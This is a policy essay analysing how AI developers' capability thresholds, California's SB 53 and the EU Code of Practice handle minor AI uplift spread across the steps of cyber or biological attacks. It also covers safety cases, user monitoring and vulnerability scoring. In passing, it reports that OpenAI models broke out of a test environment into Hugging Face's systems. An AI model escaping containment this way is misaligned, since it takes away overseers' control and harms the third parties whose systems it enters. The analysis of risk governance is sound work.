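OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High capability threshold, and also during development for those that reach Critical. A model reaches High for cyberattacks if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold, in the September 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues quote, if it provides enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use them.

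The table applies these phrases to three invented models, even though Anthropic's phrase is about weapons and the other two are about cyberattacks. The first model helps with a project whose four steps are equally hard. The second and third help with the uneven project from earlier, which has three easy steps and one hard one.

| Help from the model | Project's chance of success | "Removes existing bottlenecks" | "Additional expected harm" | "Significantly help" |
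|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all four steps from 0.5 to 0.6 | From 6.3% to 13.0% | Probably not | Yes, if attempts and losses are large enough | Unclear |
| Raises the hard step from 0.05 to 0.8 | From 3.6% to 58.3% | Yes | Yes, if attempts and losses are large enough | Yes |
| Makes the three easy steps certain | From 3.6% to 5.0% | No | Only if attempts or losses are very large | Probably not |

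Only the phrase about expected harm clearly covers the first model, which gives minor help with every step. But each company has also written other phrases, and some of them change whether that model is covered.

### OpenAI's bottlenecks

The first project's steps are equally hard, so it has no bottleneck, and people who use the model still fail each step four times in ten. OpenAI could still rate the model High, because its threshold is about bottlenecks to scaling attacks. If the main limit on attackers is the total labour an attack takes, a model that saves time on every step eases that limit. But OpenAI's examples suggest it would not rate the model High, because they describe models that automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws.

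Partial help doesn't count towards OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The model has to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. The company's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model OpenAI had designated Critical.

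The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons comes closer to testing the whole chain. A model reaches it by giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Small gains on every step would count if together they let novices succeed who would otherwise have failed. OpenAI doesn't specify how many novices, so a rise in their success rate from 6 to 13 percent might or might not meet the threshold. Its tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, but the framework has no formula for combining the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, reviews the results, and the decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

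OpenAI uses the bottleneck argument most openly for nuclear weapons. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks most closely to a list for further research. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that there are major physical barriers, such as getting fissile material. By this reasoning, help with the other steps matters little while those barriers remain.

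OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework's lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts", with examples ranging from finding relevant scientific papers to giving detailed step-by-step guidance. The next tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's wording about novices. OpenAI has no stated rule for when minor help with many steps should move a model to the next tier. Its staff could leave a model in the lowest tier if they judged each step separately, but move the same model up if they looked at how often novices finish the whole process.

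OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This matters for partial help because trials are often too small to rule much out. The laboratory trial with novices found no significant gain on the whole sequence of tasks, but its results were compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. A developer would have to count that help if it had to rule out a doubling, but not if it waited for proof.

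### Google DeepMind's expected harm

Google DeepMind's wording covers gains anywhere in the chain. Suppose people make 20 attempts a year at the project with four equal steps, and each success does $500 million of damage:

Without the model: 20 × 0.0625 × $500 million = $625 million a year

With the model: 20 × 0.1296 × $500 million = $1,296 million a year

The model adds $671 million of expected harm, and it would make no difference if all of that came from a single step.

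The wording is still vague in two places. "Severe scale" has no number and could refer to the damage from one attack or to the yearly total. "Sufficient uplift" could let a developer demand a large gain in ability before it considers the harm. The calculation also needs figures for attempts and losses, which the developer usually has to guess. Testers can check more directly whether a model removes a bottleneck, for example by seeing whether it can complete whole attacks on a simulated network.

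Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. They point out that a model could reach OpenAI's threshold first, because it depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that follows. A model could also reach Google DeepMind's first, since the first model in the table adds expected harm without removing any bottleneck, so neither threshold is always stricter. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum, which would have to specify how to treat help spread over many steps.

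### Anthropic's "significantly help"

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These include automatic filters, access controls and security controls.

In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that many models would meet the threshold if it were read literally. This is plausible, because a clear explanation of ordinary laboratory technique can significantly help a beginner. Anthropic therefore has to read the threshold more narrowly than it is written. Outsiders can't tell from the wording whether the narrower reading excludes all help that is minor at each step, or only help that is still minor when combined.

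In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its definition of the threshold for AI research and development after readers pointed out that it could be clearer. The company continues to revise its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

For cyberattacks, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" among the abilities that could pose serious risks, but added that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.) According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 removed the category in February 2026 without settling the question. Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could combine minor flaws into serious attacks. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of defenders, though no threshold in its policy required this caution.

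### Vague terms and discretion

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54 percent.

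All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

A company could score badly just because it approaches risk differently, since the criteria follow a proposal that SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, had helped to develop. The scores also measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. The study's finding about vague words still applies to the phrases quoted here. A committee with this much discretion can add up minor gains even if no rule requires it, or dismiss them one at a time, and outsiders often couldn't tell which it had done.

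### "Materially contribute" in California law

California's Senate Bill 53 uses contribution instead of bottlenecks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues treat the definition in New York's RAISE Act as the same.

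A model can contribute to an attack without doing the hardest step, so this wording can count more partial help than OpenAI's cyber threshold does. But the statute doesn't define "materially", and it limits what counts in other ways. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model has to provide expert-level assistance. Information doesn't count if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The statute also excludes harm from a model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed, so its treatment of these combinations depends on the same undefined word.

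The lowest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes models that may give "material technical assistance" to attacks using known methods, so OpenAI does not treat material help as enough for a higher rating. This doesn't contradict the law, which also requires a very large harm.

SB 53 applies to single incidents, so it leaves out harm that is large only in total. Anterola and colleagues calculate that phishing for passwords adds far more harm a year than attacks on critical infrastructure, but that only a successful attack on infrastructure would pass $1 billion in one incident. The law can therefore cover many small contributions to one disaster, but not many small crimes that together cost as much as a disaster.

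OpenAI's definitions differ from the law's. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions more than 50 fatalities and omits serious injuries. The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model's contribution to an attack that killed 100 people could therefore count under the law but fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. OpenAI says the two documents serve different purposes and may use different definitions.

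SB 53 also makes each company's own wording matter more, because the company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises safeguards once a model gives "significant" help, a regulator would first have to show that the help was significant.

### Risk modelling in the EU Code of Practice

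Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code requires them to model the pathways by which each major risk could lead to harm, and to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Describing a pathway requires stating which steps it needs and how they connect, so of the rules discussed here, this one is the most likely to reveal the combined effect of minor help. But the Code leaves developers a lot of choice over methods, so they could still treat help with each step as negligible.

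OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also the public summary that the Code requires. In it, OpenAI reports that it models risks before release and estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four categories. It is still developing a method for the fourth, harmful manipulation. The framework's tiers describe abilities in words, without probabilities, so readers can't use them to check how OpenAI combined the steps.

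### OpenAI's move to safety cases

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework. Its reasons included the evidence about Astra and an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

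In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star", because OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, when *Managing frontier AI risk* came out, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

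In a safety case, the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, whereas under a threshold someone has to show that the model is dangerous enough to meet it. Stelling and colleagues list the usual arguments in a safety case: the model lacks a dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

Partial help mainly weakens the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a developer supported this claim with tests of single steps, a reviewer could ask why the gains wouldn't compound. It isn't clear that OpenAI's reviewers will ask this. The September guidelines deal with training runs, and one of their three parts covers investigations of models that misbehave on their own. A safety case could cover that danger thoroughly but include little about how the model's help adds up for a person who wants to misuse it.

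### One answer, one user, one model or every model

Capability thresholds usually apply to a model, but a developer can also assess a single answer, everything one user does, or all the models and tools available to people. The same help can look minor at one level and serious at another.

Filters that block dangerous requests can check one answer at a time. This lets them act before the user gets any help, but it has the same weakness as testing single steps. The filter can't detect that the same user is also getting help with every other step.

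A developer can detect the combined help by looking at a user's activity over time. The Preparedness Framework lists monitoring as a safeguard that can catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for users involved in cyberattacks or biological misuse, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document by 日本時事新聞. These investigations can draw on information from several accounts.

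This kind of monitoring requires the developer to keep and examine records of many honest users, and a student's questions over a whole term might resemble the steps of a harmful project. It also works only if the developer runs the model. If people download a model's weights and run it on their own computers, the developer can't see what they do.

Assessing a whole model avoids having to watch individuals, but the developer then has to decide when a changed model needs a new assessment. OpenAI reassesses a model after an update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability, or if it plans to release the weights. A new version of a model that was below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. Small gains from several updates could therefore add up between full assessments. The fixed baseline for biology limits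 this problem, because each full assessment compares the model with the tools available in 2021 rather than with its predecessor.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* shows that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe on its own, so even a perfect assessment of each model would miss some risk. No developer can test every combination or control its competitors' models.

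Assigning responsibility is also hard when many models are available. Suppose three companies offer equally helpful models, and any one model raises a project's chance of success from 6 to 13 percent. Each model adds 7 percentage points compared with having no AI, but nothing when the other two are already available, so all three companies could truthfully report no marginal risk.

In a similar situation, where another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements. OpenAI must first assess that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would slow a decline in standards, but several companies with the same clause could still lower theirs one after another. Stelling and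 colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

The companies acknowledge that their own assessments can't solve this problem. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

### Scores for AI systems in the style of CVSS

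The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System for AI agents, which are models that can act as well as answer questions. It scores flaws in agents much as CVSS scores flaws in ordinary software. Version 0.5, from 2025, starts with a flaw's CVSS base score. The analyst also rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, memory and use of tools, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds up the ratings. The final score is the average of the base score and this total, adjusted for the current threat.

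Before that adjustment, flaw B from FIRST's example would score 7.65 in an agent with the highest rating on every feature:

(5.3 + 10) / 2 = 7.65

Flaw A, which gives an attacker full control of a machine, would score only 5.25 in an agent whose ratings add up to 2:

(8.5 + 2) / 2 = 5.25

The system rightly considers an agent's powers, because the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts on its own. But averaging can make a severe flaw look minor when the setting is harmless. It also treats CVSS scores as measured quantities, when they only rank flaws by severity.

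Combinations have little effect on the final score. Interaction with other agents is one of the ten features, so it can add at most half a point. The formula also scores one flaw at a time, so two flaws in an agent that do serious damage only when an attacker uses both could each get a low score.

A more basic limit is that the system rates flaws, and a capability can be dangerous without any flaw. A model that gives a novice excellent laboratory advice may be working exactly as its developer intended. OpenAI's tiers come closer to a severity scale for capabilities. OpenAI assigns them by judgment rather than by formula, which avoids unjustified arithmetic but makes the ratings harder to check.

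### Objections to borrowing from vulnerability scoring

Flaws and capabilities differ in ways that might make the lessons of vulnerability scoring a poor guide to model policy.

#### Patches and honest users

A vendor can usually patch a flaw without taking anything useful from customers, but removing a model's capability also takes it away from honest users. The skill that lets a model attack a system, for example, also helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. On this view, a serious rating would lead developers to remove abilities that do more good than harm.

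A capability can be rated as risky without being removed. The rating of Palo Alto Networks' flaw dropped from critical to medium when only one approved machine could reach the management page, even though the flaw was still there. OpenAI similarly argues that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives stronger abilities to vetted defenders through its Daybreak programme and to vetted life scientists through its Rosalind programme.

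Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying the harm expected under public access by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model. If vetting cut exposure to a tenth, their estimate of total harm would fall from $67.9 billion a year to $6.8 billion. Nobody has measured these factors well, and Anterola and colleagues call them the weakest part of their evidence. The discount for restricted access also applies only while the developer controls access, so it is much less convincing for a model with downloadable weights.

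#### Records of past harm

Security teams can compare severity scores with records of real attacks. Biology has almost no such records, so a score there might give a false sense of precision because nobody can check it. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold in biology, and they use their method there only to identify what evidence is missing.

CVSS base scores come from expert comparisons, not attack records, and experts could rank biological capabilities in the same way. But biology would lack the later correction that cybersecurity gets from a list of exploited flaws, which shows that attackers ignore many of the highly rated ones.

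The cyber records are also less complete than the objection implies. The FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide estimate of $500 billion that includes spending on defence, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. That estimate comes partly from scaling up one British survey of businesses and one American survey of individuals, so it isn't a count of recorded incidents.

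OpenAI says some new risks may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred. This is a good reason not to wait for a disaster, but it doesn't show how much partial help should count.

#### What a test can prove

A model can do at least what it does in a test, but better instructions or software might bring out more. This makes it hard to be sure that its help with a step is really minor.

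Security scoring deals with a similar uncertainty by assuming a capable attacker, and OpenAI does much the same. It tests model versions that almost never refuse, with the best supporting software it has, and still treats the result as a lower bound. But a small measurement error matters more when help compounds. Suppose a model raises the chance of success on each of a project's four steps from 50 to 65 percent, but tests show a rise to only 60 percent. The project's overall chance of success is then 18 percent, while the test results imply 13 percent.

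#### Ordinary science and coding

Almost any useful model helps with some step of a harmful project, because such projects involve reading papers, writing code and solving practical problems. A policy that counted every contribution would restrict ordinary science and programming, but ignoring them all would miss the cases where they combine into serious harm.

The same choice arose in vulnerability scoring, where Stephens ranked a minor flaw higher only when it completed a route through a particular system. OpenAI applies part of this idea when it chooses which model risks to track. It requires a plausible causal pathway from the capability to severe harm, so general usefulness isn't enough. A developer could go further and count minor help only when it covers enough of a pathway to change the chance of severe harm.

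Suppose a million people ask a model about biology, and ten of them intend harm. If a fifth of all users get help with at least one step of some harmful project, a rule that counts every contribution would flag 200,000 people. If one user in a thousand gets help with every required step, a rule that counts only complete sets of steps would flag 1,000. Even if those 1,000 included all ten who intend harm, the other 990 would not intend any, so investigators would still have to review each case before acting. The narrower rule would also miss a skilled person who needs help with only two steps, a serious gap if skilled people are the most likely to succeed.
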